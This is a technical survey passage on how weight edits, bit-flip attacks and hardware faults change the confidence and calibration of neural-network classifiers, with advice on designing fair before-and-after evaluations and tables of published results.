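The softmax derivatives in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) lead to the same formula. A class gains probability only if its logit rises by more than A, the probability-weighted average change. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If an edit raises the second logit by 0.1, A is 0.0114, and the formula predicts that confidence falls by 0.844 × 0.0114 = 0.0096, even though the top class's logit hasn't changed. The exact fall is 0.0100.

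If an edit adds the same amount to every logit, each Δ_k equals A and no probability changes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states this in matrix form, where multiplying the matrix of softmax derivatives by a vector of equal logit changes gives zero. Adding 100 to every bias in the last layer would therefore change none of the measures, apart from rounding errors.

Small changes in the logits barely affect near-certain outputs. When p_k is close to 1, the average A consists almost entirely of Δ_k, so Δ_k − A is close to zero. According to a bound in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025), if no logit moves by more than a small amount d, p_k changes by at most about 2p_k(1 − p_k)d. With d = 0.1, a confidence of 0.5 can move by up to 0.05, but a confidence of 0.99 by only about 0.002. The small-change formula can be badly wrong for large changes. If the top class has a probability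 of 0.999 and an edit adds 10 to the logit of the only other class, the formula predicts a fall of 0.01, but the probability drops to 0.04.

A near-certain output is equally insensitive to small weight changes whether it is right or wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues show this for the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights change, in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Researchers have long hoped that "flat" networks, those with low curvature, would also be more reliable. For one input, the total curvature with respect to the last layer's weights is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over all classes, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, multiplied by the sum of the squared activations entering that layer. The first factor approaches 0 as the confidence approaches 1, and neither factor depends on which class is correct.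 In ReLU networks built from linear, convolutional and batch-normalisation layers, the earlier layers inherit their curvature from the last one. An evaluator who finds that small weight changes hardly affect the outputs has therefore learned little about whether those outputs are right.

### Rescaling the last layer

The cleanest example of an edit that changes only the confidence is to multiply all weights and biases of the last layer by the same positive factor. Every logit grows or shrinks by that factor, so their order, and hence every label, stays the same. The factor is the inverse of what machine-learning researchers call the softmax temperature, a setting they often use to recalibrate classifiers. For an input with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the effect is:

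| Factor | Logits | Logit margin | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.629 | 0.906 |
| 1 (clean model) | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 0 | 4 | 0.980 | 0.107 |

Accuracy and the share of changed labels are the same in all three rows. But at an acceptance threshold of 0.9, this input would go to a person under the clean model but be accepted automatically after doubling, even if its label is wrong.

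In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that multiplying the logits by a larger factor always lowers the entropy, unless all logits are equal. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the factor is minus the factor times the variance of the original logits, weighted by the rescaled probabilities. Because a variance is never negative, the entropy cannot rise as the factor grows. As the factor approaches zero, the output approaches a uniform distribution. As it grows without limit, the top class's probability approaches one, unless classes tie for the largest logit.

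The biases have to be scaled by the same factor as the weights, or the predicted label can change. Suppose the weights contribute 2.0 to the logit of one class and 2.5 to that of another, and the biases add 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The first class leads by 3.0 to 2.5. Tripling only the weights gives 7.0 and 7.5, so the label changes. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that preserves every label, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Any other linear transformation changes the label for some possible set of logits, although a finite test set may not contain one.

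Rescaling the logits can also change the order in which a classifier ranks its inputs by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the rescaled confidence depends on all the probabilities, so two inputs with equal confidence can differ in confidence after rescaling. For example, doubling the logits raises the confidence of an output of (0.60, 0.40, 0) to 0.69 and that of (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) to 0.79, which reverses their order. The order stays the same with two classes, but with three or more, rescaling alone can change the risk-coverage curve as well as the calibration.

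Walter and colleagues used rescaling to control the flatness of trained networks. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and altered test images in 25 small steps designed to cause errors. With large factors, the loss stayed almost constant over many steps and then rose suddenly. Their model has no last-layer biases, so the label changes at the same step whatever the factor. The nearly constant loss therefore does not mean that the rescaled network resists the attack for longer.

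### When the label changes

An edit that moves the logits unequally can change the label, and in the last layer the condition for this is simple. Each weight there connects one activation to one class. If the edit changes the weight by δ and the activation is h, the logit of that class changes by δ × h. Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, show that raising the logit of a competing class changes the label once

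δ > (logit of the predicted class − logit of the competing class) / h.

The same condition applies to lowering the logit of the predicted class, with the runner-up as the competitor. For a bias, the activation h is 1. With a logit margin of 2, the runner-up's weight has to rise by more than 4 to change the prediction if the activation is 0.5, but by just over 0.5 if the activation is 4. If the activation is zero, changing that weight can't affect the output for this input.

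Confidence changes well before the label does. In the example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, raising the second logit by 1.9 leaves the first class narrowly ahead, but its probability falls from 0.844 to 0.512.

Adding δ to the bias of a unit in the second-to-last layer affects all the logits at once, through the weights that connect the unit to the classes. As long as the unit stays active, the gap between two classes' logits changes by δ times the difference between their two weights, so it stays the same if those weights are equal.

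Alam and colleagues measured how often a single fault changes a label in a small network that reproduces a lookup table used in encryption. They tried every possible wrong value of each weight and bias, one at a time. Of about 264 million combinations of fault and input, 6,978 produced a wrong output. Training with a penalty on large weights reduced the rate from 0.00264% to 0.0000121%. These networks stored their weights as integers with a limited range, which also limits δ.

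More generally, the label cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, tested whether training for wider margins makes quantized networks more tolerant of bit errors. Their loss function subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's logit during training, so the network must put that class further ahead to achieve a low loss. They then flipped random bits in the trained weights. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, accuracy was 15.32% higher than with the standard loss when the weights had 4 bits and 1% of the bits were flipped. The benefit was smaller for 8-bit weights. The new loss increased the average logit margin about twentyfold on two data sets and about threefold on two others, where error tolerance was lower. The networks and the difficulty of the tasks also differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence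 that larger margins caused the higher tolerance.

Logit margins are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every margin, but it also doubles the effect of any error from an earlier layer, so the network tolerates those errors no better than before. Yayla and Kumar limit the logits to a fixed range during training, which keeps the network from satisfying the loss simply by enlarging its logits. Their stated reason is that the network could otherwise satisfy the loss by shifting all logits together, but such a shift leaves the margins unchanged.

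Their results concern accuracy under random errors. Wider logit margins also tend to raise confidence, including on wrong predictions, so a network trained to have them may keep its predicted labels under bit errors and still be badly calibrated.

### Two kinds of collapse

If an edit changes the logits by much more than their margins on most inputs, accuracy falls to about chance. Confidence can then rise or fall, depending on whether the edit overwhelms the signal from the input or removes it.

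Changing a single bias can swamp the signal. Abumandour and colleagues explain that a convolutional layer adds each bias to every output of one channel, or feature map. In a network that calculates with integers, flipping a high-order bit of the bias drives the whole channel to its upper or lower limit on every input. The saturated channel then carries no information about the image. The disturbance also spreads through the network. In ResNet18, a single flip in the high-precision tensors changed a median of 54% of all intermediate activations by more than 10%, and the median accuracy loss was 75 points. For a flip in the 8-bit weights, the median was 1% of activations, with a median accuracy loss of zero. A defence that clips unusually large activations did not help, because 8-bit networks already clip them to almost the same range and a saturated channel stays within it.

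Abumandour and colleagues measured accuracy and logits rather than confidence, so the effect of saturation on confidence is an inference. Suppose the logits of a ten-class network normally lie between 0 and 5, and a saturated channel adds 20 to the logit for "ship" on every image. Confidence in "ship" then always exceeds 0.99999. But saturation does not guarantee such high confidence. If the channel added 20 to the logits for two classes, the predicted label would still depend on the image, and confidence could lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.99.

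The best-studied case of a lost signal is pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero to save computation. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) describes how pruning reduces the variance of the activations at each layer and how these reductions accumulate. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only 7% is left after the last layer. In severe cases, the network can no longer distinguish between inputs. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a method called REFLOW repairs such networks without updating any trainable weight, which suggests that the surviving weights still contain useful information. An adversarial edit that shrinks or deletes many weights could cause the same kind of collapse.

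If no signal from the input reaches the logits, they consist only of constants, such as the last layer's biases, and the predicted probabilities are the same for every input. With ten equal constants, the confidence is 0.10. Raising one of them by 0.5 increases the confidence to 0.155, but raising it by 10 increases the confidence to above 0.999. Losing the signal therefore produces nearly uniform probabilities only when the remaining constants are similar.

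In their typical forms, both collapses leave accuracy at about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, but mean predictive confidence rises from 0.90 in the clean model to almost 1 with saturation and falls to 0.10 with a lost signal. Log-loss averages at least 13.5 nats in the "ship" example, because 90% of the images are not ships and each of those has a loss of at least 15 nats. The flat output has a loss of 2.30 nats on every image.

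### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

A large edit can have no effect while a tiny one ruins the network, partly because of normalisation, a step between layers that keeps activations in a standard range. Layer normalisation takes a layer's outputs for the current input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the outputs are 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.633, so the last output becomes (6 − 4)/1.633 ≈ 1.22. Doubling all of the layer's weights and biases changes the outputs to 4, 8 and 12, but it also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is still 1.22. The predictions stay the same, except for a very small difference caused by a constant that the software adds to avoid division by zero. The cancellation is only partial if the network adds the layer's output to a signal that bypasses the layer before normalising.

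Batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations from many inputs. During training it computes them from the current batch, but a deployed network normally uses fixed values stored during training. Doubling the previous layer therefore changes the normalised output. With a stored mean of 4 and standard deviation of 1.63, the last output in the example becomes (12 − 4)/1.63 = 4.90 instead of 1.22. Shrinking the weights has the opposite effect, making the activations too small for the stored values. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) reports that weakened activations in pruned networks are outside the expected range when they reach batch-normalisation layers, which contributes to the collapse of the predictions. Enlarging the surviving weights to restore part of the lost variance can improve the predictions without labels or further training.

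The effect of a weight edit also depends on how the weights are stored. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, analyse quantized layers that store integer weights with a shared scale and a shared offset. The network subtracts the offset from each integer and multiplies the result by the scale, so an error in the offset or the scale affects every weight in the layer. In a layer with 1,000 8-bit weights, an 8-bit offset and a 32-bit scale, the offset and scale take up only 40 of 8,040 bits, which random faults rarely hit. Like the biases, they therefore matter far more for adversarial weight edits than for random faults.

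In the last layer, flipping a bit in the shared scale affects the probabilities very differently from flipping one in the shared offset, although both flips count equally in an edit budget measured in bits. If the biases use the same scale as the weights, an error in the scale multiplies all the logits by the same factor. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of a floating-point scale doubles or halves it, so a single bit can produce the confidence changes in the rescaling table. An error in the offset adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged as long as no logit reaches a clipping limit.

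The effect of an edit also depends on the layers between the edited layer and the output. Bacellar and colleagues note that when a unit is already active, ReLU passes on a positive error in full, but a negative error can lower the unit's output no further than zero. To study depth, they use a simplified model in which every layer multiplies the size of an error by the same factor. Over 20 layers, the error's average squared size shrinks to 1.5% of the original if the factor is 0.9 and grows 45-fold if it is 1.1. Two edits of equal size in different layers can therefore have very different effects on the logits.

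## Setting up a fair before-and-after test

The size of a weight edit is a poor guide to its effect, so an evaluator has to run the edited model and measure the change. The evaluator gives the clean and edited models the same inputs and subtracts the clean model's measurements from the edited model's. Most of the work is in choosing the edits and finding out how far the results apply to other edits, networks and inputs.

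### The attacker's aim, access and budget

The evaluator first writes down what the attacker wants, because the aim determines the main measure. This is selective risk at a confidence threshold if the attacker wants errors to pass that threshold, or coverage if the attacker wants to overload human reviewers. An evaluator who instead computes a dozen measures and picks the most striking may be reporting a chance result. The evaluator then states the edit budget and the attacker's access, which includes knowledge of the weights, sample data, and which stored tensors the attacker can reach.

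Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) complain in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* that evaluations of bit-flip attacks often have no budget. The usual test keeps flipping bits until a ten-class network's accuracy drops to 11%, close to guessing, and then counts the flips. Hector and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 five times, using a different seed each time to set the random starting weights. They attacked each network five times and averaged the number of flips needed to reach each of four accuracy targets.

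| Target accuracy | Average flips, most fragile network | Average flips, most resistant network |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 13.2 | 19.6 |
| 11% | 42.6 | 113.2 |

In all five networks, more than two thirds of the flips lowered accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the classifier was already useless. The total number of flips is therefore a poor measure of how easily an attacker can do serious damage. Hector and colleagues recommend using a fixed number of flips or several intermediate targets. Fixed numbers, such as 1, 5 and 20 flips, are better for measuring confidence, because confidence can fall with the first few flips and rise again when the network starts predicting one class for nearly every input.

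### Fixing everything except the weights

The original and edited models must be tested with the same number format, preprocessing, software and hardware. Batch normalisation must use its stored means and standard deviations, as it does in deployment. Recomputing them from each test batch can cancel the effect of an edit that doubles a layer's weights, and the evaluator will then miss a change that affects the deployed model.

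Rounding can also erase an edit before the test starts. If a quantized layer has a step size of 0.01 and the evaluator adds 0.004 to a weight, the weight rounds back to its old value. The evaluator can detect this by reading the weights back after loading. Running the clean model twice also helps, because parallel arithmetic on graphics cards can give slightly different results each time. The evaluator should disregard any change no larger than the difference between the two clean runs.

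### Separate data for finding and measuring an edit

The search for an adversarial weight edit tunes the edit to particular images, so damage on those images tends to overstate damage on new ones. According to Hector and colleagues, the original bit-flip attack searched on a small sample of the test set. They searched on 256 training images instead and kept the test set for measurement.

Picking the worst of several edits causes a similar bias. Suppose 20 edits have the same true effect on mean confidence, and the evaluator measures each on 400 images with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the edit that looks worst will on average appear about 0.019 worse than it is. The evaluator should therefore pick the worst edit on one set of images and measure it on another, and should also use separate data to fit a temperature or an acceptance threshold.

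### Paired differences, distributions and classes

Running both models on the same inputs lets the evaluator compute the difference for each input, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard images. Suppose confidence has a standard deviation of 0.15 in the clean model and 0.25 in the edited one, with a correlation of 0.6. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a standard error of 0.002 with 10,000 inputs. If the models were tested on separate sets of 10,000 inputs, the standard error would be 0.0029, and reaching the paired test's precision would take about twice as many inputs per model.

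ECE and AURC are computed over a set of inputs. To see how much sampling error affects the measured change in each, the evaluator can resample the test set many times with replacement, keeping its size the same, and recompute the change each time. Each input's clean and edited outputs must stay together. The spread of the recomputed changes indicates the sampling error, but resampling doesn't remove the bias of ECE.

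A mean can also hide an effect that is confined to one class. If mean confidence falls by 0.01 in a ten-class test, every class may have lost 0.01, or one class may have lost 0.10 and the others nothing. Reports should therefore include percentiles of the per-input change and results for each class. However, averages for small classes are noisy. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so if the per-input change has a standard deviation of 0.20, the average for a class has a standard error of 0.028. Even if the edit had no average effect on any class, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show a change of more than two standard errors by chance.

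### A baseline of random edits

A large effect from an adversarial weight edit could mean that the attacker chose well or that the network fails under almost any edit of that size. Random edits with the same budget distinguish between these explanations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison with ResNet-34, an image classifier. They changed every weight by the same amount, up or down. In one version chance decided the directions. In the other they used the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight has to move to increase the loss. On CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracy was 94.3%, the results were:

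| Change in each weight | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, gradient-chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | within 0.1 points of 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | within 0.1 points of 94.3% | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At a budget of 0.001, the choice of directions accounts for the entire 58-point loss. At 0.1, the network is fragile even to random edits, so an evaluator who tested only this budget would see no difference between adversarial and random edits. It is therefore worth testing several budgets, including some at which random edits do little.

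The gap is wide because a network has so many weights. For a small edit, the change in loss is roughly the length of the edit times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for an edit along the gradient, but typically about 1/√k for an edit in a random direction among k weights, or 0.001 for a million weights. The same applies to mean predictive confidence, as long as it changes smoothly with the weights. Sun and colleagues also tried 10,000 random edits on a language model. The loss changed by less than 0.00007 in 99.5% of them, while they estimated a change of 0.044, more than 600 times as large, for a gradient-based edit of the same length.

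Sun and colleagues lowered ResNet-34's ImageNet accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2% with a gradient-chosen weight change of 0.001, but they computed the gradients on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. This may have inflated the damage, though it probably doesn't explain most of it, since their CIFAR-10 gradients came from training images and accuracy fell even more.

The random edits should also match the adversarial one in location. In the quantized classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues studied, flips spread evenly over all bits rarely hit the sensitive biases. Suppose an adversarial edit that flips only bias bits lowers mean confidence by 0.40, while random flips anywhere lower it by 0.01 and random flips within the same biases lower it by 0.35. Most of the drop then comes from targeting the biases rather than from choosing particular bits within them. An evaluator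 who compared the edit only with random flips anywhere would attribute nearly all of the drop to the attacker's search for particular bits.

Random edits also provide a simple significance test. If the adversarial weight edit were no different from a random draw, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing a larger effect than all of 99 random edits.

### How many inputs, edits and networks

An estimate of the average effect of random edits has sampling error from both the inputs and the edits. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 random edits on the same 10,000 inputs. For each edit, the change in confidence varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the edit's mean change has a standard error of 0.20/√10,000 = 0.002. The 20 means vary between edits with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their average estimates the mean effect of all edits within the budget with a standard error of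 0.05/√20 = 0.011, more than five times the standard error for a single edit.

Adding more inputs would therefore barely reduce the standard error, but testing 80 edits instead of 20 would halve it. A common mistake is to treat the 20 × 10,000 differences as 200,000 independent measurements. This gives a standard error of about 0.0005, more than 20 times too small.

Detecting rare collapses takes even more edits. If 1% of random edits make the network collapse, a test of 20 edits has an 82% chance of finding none. If none of the 20 causes a collapse, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

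The evaluator can test fewer edits by sampling more heavily from the bits whose effects vary. Suppose 99% of the bits never affect confidence, while flipping one of the remaining 1% lowers it by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The mean change over all bits is then −0.004. A thousand random flips will hit only about ten sensitive bits, so the standard error will be 35% of the mean. If the evaluator knows which bits are sensitive, they can flip 900 of them and use the other 100 flips to check the rest. Weighting the two groups' results by their share of all bits then reduces the standard error to under 2% of the mean.

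*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. For each layer and bit position, it groups the stored values into ranges in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It tests more flips in ranges that are common or whose outcome is hard to predict. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, it needed 79,426 flips to estimate how often a flip in the weights changes the label, with a target margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. An earlier statistical method needed 753,050 flips and gave almost the same estimates.

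Bires and colleagues also checked their method against a full enumeration of 9.4 million faults in ResNet8's activations, and its errors stayed within the margin. They measured label changes rather than confidence, so an evaluator measuring confidence would have to set the allocation by how much the change in confidence varies within each range. The method estimates averages over random faults and isn't designed to find the worst edit.

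Networks vary as well. In the VGG-11 experiment, the five networks needed an average of 73 flips to fall to 11% accuracy, with a standard error of 12. The 25 attacks provide only five independent samples because they were run on five networks. If a defence raised the number of flips from 73 to 90 in a single network, the training seed alone could explain the increase.

Hector and colleagues also found that an earlier paper gave two different averages for the same VGG-11 model, 56.6 and 16.4 flips. Rerunning the original code gave a result closer to 56. The earlier researchers had published a network that needed only 10 flips, but its weights were unusual. Each layer had one weight with a size of about 3, and nearly all the others were close to zero. The largest weight sets the step size in this quantization, so a single flip moved a small weight unusually far.

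Results for one architecture may not apply to another. Changing the learning rate made no difference to how many flips ResNet-20 needed, but it changed the number by about 45 in a fully connected digit classifier.

### Adversarial edits come from a search

Averaging results suits random edits but not adversarial ones, because an attacker will use the most damaging edit available. The evaluator should report the most damaging edit found, along with the search methods tried, the number of restarts and model evaluations, and the data used. The damage from that edit is only a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

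Hector and colleagues describe a search that made a network look more robust than it was. They added a convolutional layer to the front of their fully connected digit classifier and ran the standard search, which considers every layer but evaluates each flip on its own. It put almost all its flips into the last layer. When they restricted the search to the first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. The standard search had missed flips that do more damage in combination. Without the added layer, the search restricted to the first layer needed almost 40 more flips than the standard search to reduce accuracy to 50%. Neither search was reliably stronger, so an evaluator should run several and keep the most damaging result.

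The search also has to optimize for the stated aim. A search for the largest drop in accuracy can fail completely on a network whose confidence an attacker could easily inflate. The evaluator needs an exhaustive test or a formal proof to conclude that no harmful edit exists within a budget.

### Faults that real hardware can produce

An attacker who can write to the model file can make any edit, so the evaluator may simulate any edit. An attacker who relies on Rowhammer has far fewer options. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% of memory cells that can flip, and their positions vary by device. Two early backdoor attacks on ResNet-20 nevertheless required 84 and 12 freely chosen flips. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) estimates that an attacker can realistically flip about one bit per memory page. A typical 4,096-byte page holds 4,096 8-bit weights, so a small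 layer may fit on one page, and a simulated edit that flips five of its bits may be impossible in practice.

Abumandour and colleagues tested how much such limits matter by simulating memory in which only 0.01 bits per million can flip, which made the chance that a particular bit could be flipped about 0.26%. Three earlier attacks that need exact bits never reduced any of the networks to chance accuracy. Their own attack, which can use any bit within certain tensors, did so in up to 84% of runs. A survey of 40 modules had found a median of 33 flippable bits per million, so the simulated memory was unusually resistant. For a realistic test, the evaluator can restrict the edits to flips recorded on real chips, as Hong and colleagues did. The direction of each flip also matters, because a given cell may flip only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0.

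Simulation can also underestimate the damage from accidental faults. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) studied flip-flops, the small circuits that hold numbers during a calculation. Common software tools flip a bit in a randomly chosen weight or activation, as if all were equally likely to fail. But numbers in layers that take longer to compute stay in the hardware longer, so they are more exposed to faults. The tools also leave out the circuits that control the calculation, where a fault usually crashes the chip. Software simulation estimated that a fault reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 0.7% on average, while the corrected estimate was 11.4%.

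These corrections do not apply to edits of stored weights. Tyagi and colleagues assume that error correction protects main memory, and a flip-flop may hold a faulty weight for only a few multiplications. But a weight altered in memory is wrong every time the network uses it, which is what the software tools assume.

### Mistakes in the calculation

Extreme weights can push a network's results beyond the largest number the format can hold, and softmax then returns invalid values instead of probabilities. Some averaging functions skip these values without warning. Suppose an edited model returns invalid values for 300 of 1,000 images and has a mean confidence of 0.88 on the rest, compared with 0.90 for the clean model on all images. The evaluator would report a drop of 0.02 for a model that fails on 30% of its inputs. The evaluator should therefore report the share of invalid outputs separately.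 For accuracy and coverage, the evaluator should treat invalid outputs as the deployed system would. That system may still return a label, because picking the largest of several invalid numbers often yields the first class. Discarding failures can reverse a conclusion. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that the main control circuits never fail, which removes most crashes, their estimated loss of accuracy fell slightly below that of the software tools.

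Recalibrating only the edited model can hide the change that the test should detect. If an edit doubles all logits, refitting the temperature doubles it too and restores the old probabilities, so the measured change is zero. But the deployed model keeps its old temperature, so its confidence stays inflated. The main comparison should therefore use the deployed settings for both models. A second comparison can recalibrate both models on the same separate data to show how much of the damage recalibration would repair.

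The ECE values of two models are comparable only if they are calculated with the same estimator, number of bins and inputs. For example, the earlier model with two groups of 500 predictions has an ECE of 0 with one bin and 0.10 with two. A published ECE for the clean model can therefore differ from a newly calculated one for the edited model even if the edit didn't change calibration.

### Reporting checklist

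- Attacker's aim and access, edit budget, and main measure, all chosen before the test
- Architectures, training seeds, number format, preprocessing and calibration settings
- Data used to find the edits, to choose among them and to measure them
- Clean values, edited values and paired differences, with percentiles and per-class results
- Random edits with the same budget, both across all weights and in the tensors that the attacker targeted
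- Number of inputs, edits and networks, with a standard error that reflects all three
- Worst adversarial edit found, and the effort spent on the search
- Share of invalid outputs and how the calculation treated them
- ECE estimator, number of bins and sample size
- Evidence that the assumed attacker or hardware could produce the edits

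## What experiments have found about confidence under weight errors

Most experiments on altered weights report only accuracy. The most informative measurements of confidence come from engineering research on reducing the energy memory uses. Memory uses less energy at a lower voltage, but some cells return wrong bits if the voltage drops too far. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) estimated that tolerating errors in 1% of a network's stored bits would allow memory energy savings of roughly 30%. They trained image classifiers in several ways and, for some of them, recorded both mean confidence and classification error before and after random bit errors.

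### Equal bit error rates, different confidence gaps

Stutz and colleagues' main network was SimpleNet, an image classifier with 5.5 million weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and stored as 8-bit integers. At a bit error rate of 1%, each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping, so about 440,000 bits flip and nearly 8% of the weights contain at least one wrong bit. They averaged the network's error over 50 random patterns of flips. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, an extended study by Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), reports a signal-to-noise ratio of −0.65 decibels, a severe disturbance in which the squared errors in the weights add up to about 1.2 times the sum of the squared weights.

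The networks differ mainly in their use of weight clipping and label smoothing during training. Weight clipping resets any weight outside a fixed range, such as −0.15 to 0.15, to the nearest limit. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and to share the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine classes.

The table shows each value without bit errors and then at a 1% bit error rate. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, calculated on the assumption that the published confidences and errors come from the same images and flip patterns. The last two rows come from the 2021 study.

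| Training | Mean confidence | Test error | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 97.42% → 78.43% | 4.32% → 32.05% | +1.7 → +10.5 |
| Clipping at 0.15 | 96.90% → 88.41% | 4.42% → 13.08% | +1.3 → +1.5 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 96.66% → 92.97% | 4.82% → 8.93% | +1.5 → +1.9 |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 95.90% → 94.73% | 5.44% → 7.18% | +1.3 → +1.9 |
| Clipping at 0.025 | 84.69% → 83.28% | 7.10% → 8.18% | −8.2 → −8.5 |
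| Clipping at 0.15, label smoothing | 88.22% → 47.55% | 4.67% → 29.40% | −7.1 → −23.1 |
| Clipping at 0.1, label smoothing | 87.90% → 78.89% | 4.82% → 10.59% | −7.3 → −10.5 |
| Clipping at 0.05, label smoothing | 87.41% → 85.04% | 5.30% → 7.30% | −7.3 → −7.7 |
| Clipping at 0.1, batch normalisation | 97.09% → 84.86% | 4.46% → 18.32% | +1.6 → +3.2 |
| Separate clipping per layer, 0.2 | 96.68% → 95.83% | 4.71% → 6.53% | +1.4 → +2.4 |

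Without clipping or label smoothing, weight errors reduce accuracy faster than confidence and leave the network overconfident by more than 10 points. With clipping at 0.15, confidence falls by 8.5 points and accuracy by 8.7, so the gap between them barely changes. When label smoothing is added to clipping, confidence falls by 40.7 points and accuracy by 24.7, which leaves the network underconfident by 23 points.

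After the bit errors, the unclipped network has an accuracy of 68% and the smoothed network with clipping at 0.15 has 71%, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would rate them about equal. But their mean confidences are 78% and 48%. Because ECE can't be smaller than the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, average ECE must be at least 10.5 points for the unclipped network and 23 points for the smoothed one. The gap of the unsmoothed network with clipping at 0.15 stayed nearly constant, but its ECE may still have risen.

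A network's initial confidence did not reliably indicate how stable that confidence would be under weight errors. The network with clipping at 0.025 starts with a mean confidence of 84.69% and loses 1.4 points, while the unclipped network starts at 97.42% and loses 19 points. The smoothed network with clipping at 0.15 starts at 88.22% and loses the most.

In all ten networks the gap moves away from zero, so any existing overconfidence or underconfidence grows. Several of these shifts are only a few tenths of a point, and the networks share a data set and mostly the same design, so the pattern still needs testing on other data sets and designs. The large shifts are more reliable. For the unclipped network, the error rate has a standard deviation of 6 points across flip patterns, so its average over 50 patterns has a standard error of about 0.85 points, not counting differences between training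 runs. Because of the 6-point spread, individual memory chips, each with its own pattern of faulty cells, could do much better or worse than the average.

These averages don't separate correct predictions from wrong ones. After the bit errors, the mean confidence of the unclipped network's wrong predictions could have been anywhere from 33% to 100%. It can't have been lower, because even 100% confidence on every correct prediction would not account for the overall mean. An evaluator therefore can't calculate from the table how many wrong predictions would pass an acceptance threshold of 0.9.

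### Why smaller weights kept confidence steadier

Halving every weight in a layer halves the absolute error from a flipped bit, but it also halves the signal. Stutz and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that clipping helps simply because small weights suffer small errors. In their measurements, clipping at 0.1 increased the average error relative to the largest allowed weight.

One proposed explanation for why limiting weight size makes a network more robust to weight errors is redundancy. Cross-entropy training rewards high confidence, which requires large differences between the logits. A network that can't use large weights has to produce these differences by combining many small ones, so each wrong weight matters less.

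For example, a unit with ten inputs, all equal to 1, produces an output of 1 whether it has one weight of 1 and nine of 0, or ten weights of 0.1. Quantization sets its range by the largest weight, so flipping the top bit of any weight shifts the output by about 1 in the first version, which can wipe out the signal, but by only about 0.1 in the second. Hector and colleagues examined an unusually fragile VGG-11 network that had the same weakness as the first version.

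Stutz and colleagues also found that clipping left fewer weights at zero and more of them close to the limit, as their explanation predicts. They then used label smoothing to test it. Smoothing removes the reward for very high confidence, so the network should need fewer weights and tolerate fewer errors. With clipping at 0.15, the error rate under bit errors did rise, from 13.08% to 29.40%. (Their text gives 13.18% for the first figure, but the table has 13.08%.)

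This test can't separate the effect of redundancy from that of narrower logit margins, which smoothing also produces. With smoothing, the target probability is 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each other class, which corresponds to a logit margin of ln 81, or about 4.4. A wider margin would increase the training loss, whereas without smoothing the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Smaller margins alone would make labels easier to change, as the experiments of Yayla and Kumar with wider margins suggest. They would also make confidence more sensitive, because a small logit change moves a probability of 0.90 about nine times as far as a probability of 0.99.

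The smoothed networks provide better evidence for redundancy. All three have a clean confidence between 87% and 88.3%, so their outputs start at about the same sensitivity. Yet confidence falls by 40.7 points with clipping at 0.15, by 9.0 at 0.1 and by 2.4 at 0.05. Tighter clipping must therefore protect these networks in some way other than by changing their starting confidence, and redundancy is a plausible explanation. Smoothing also does little harm when clipping is tight, adding only about one point to the fall in confidence at 0.05, compared with 32 points at 0.15.

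### Normalisation, rounding and training on errors

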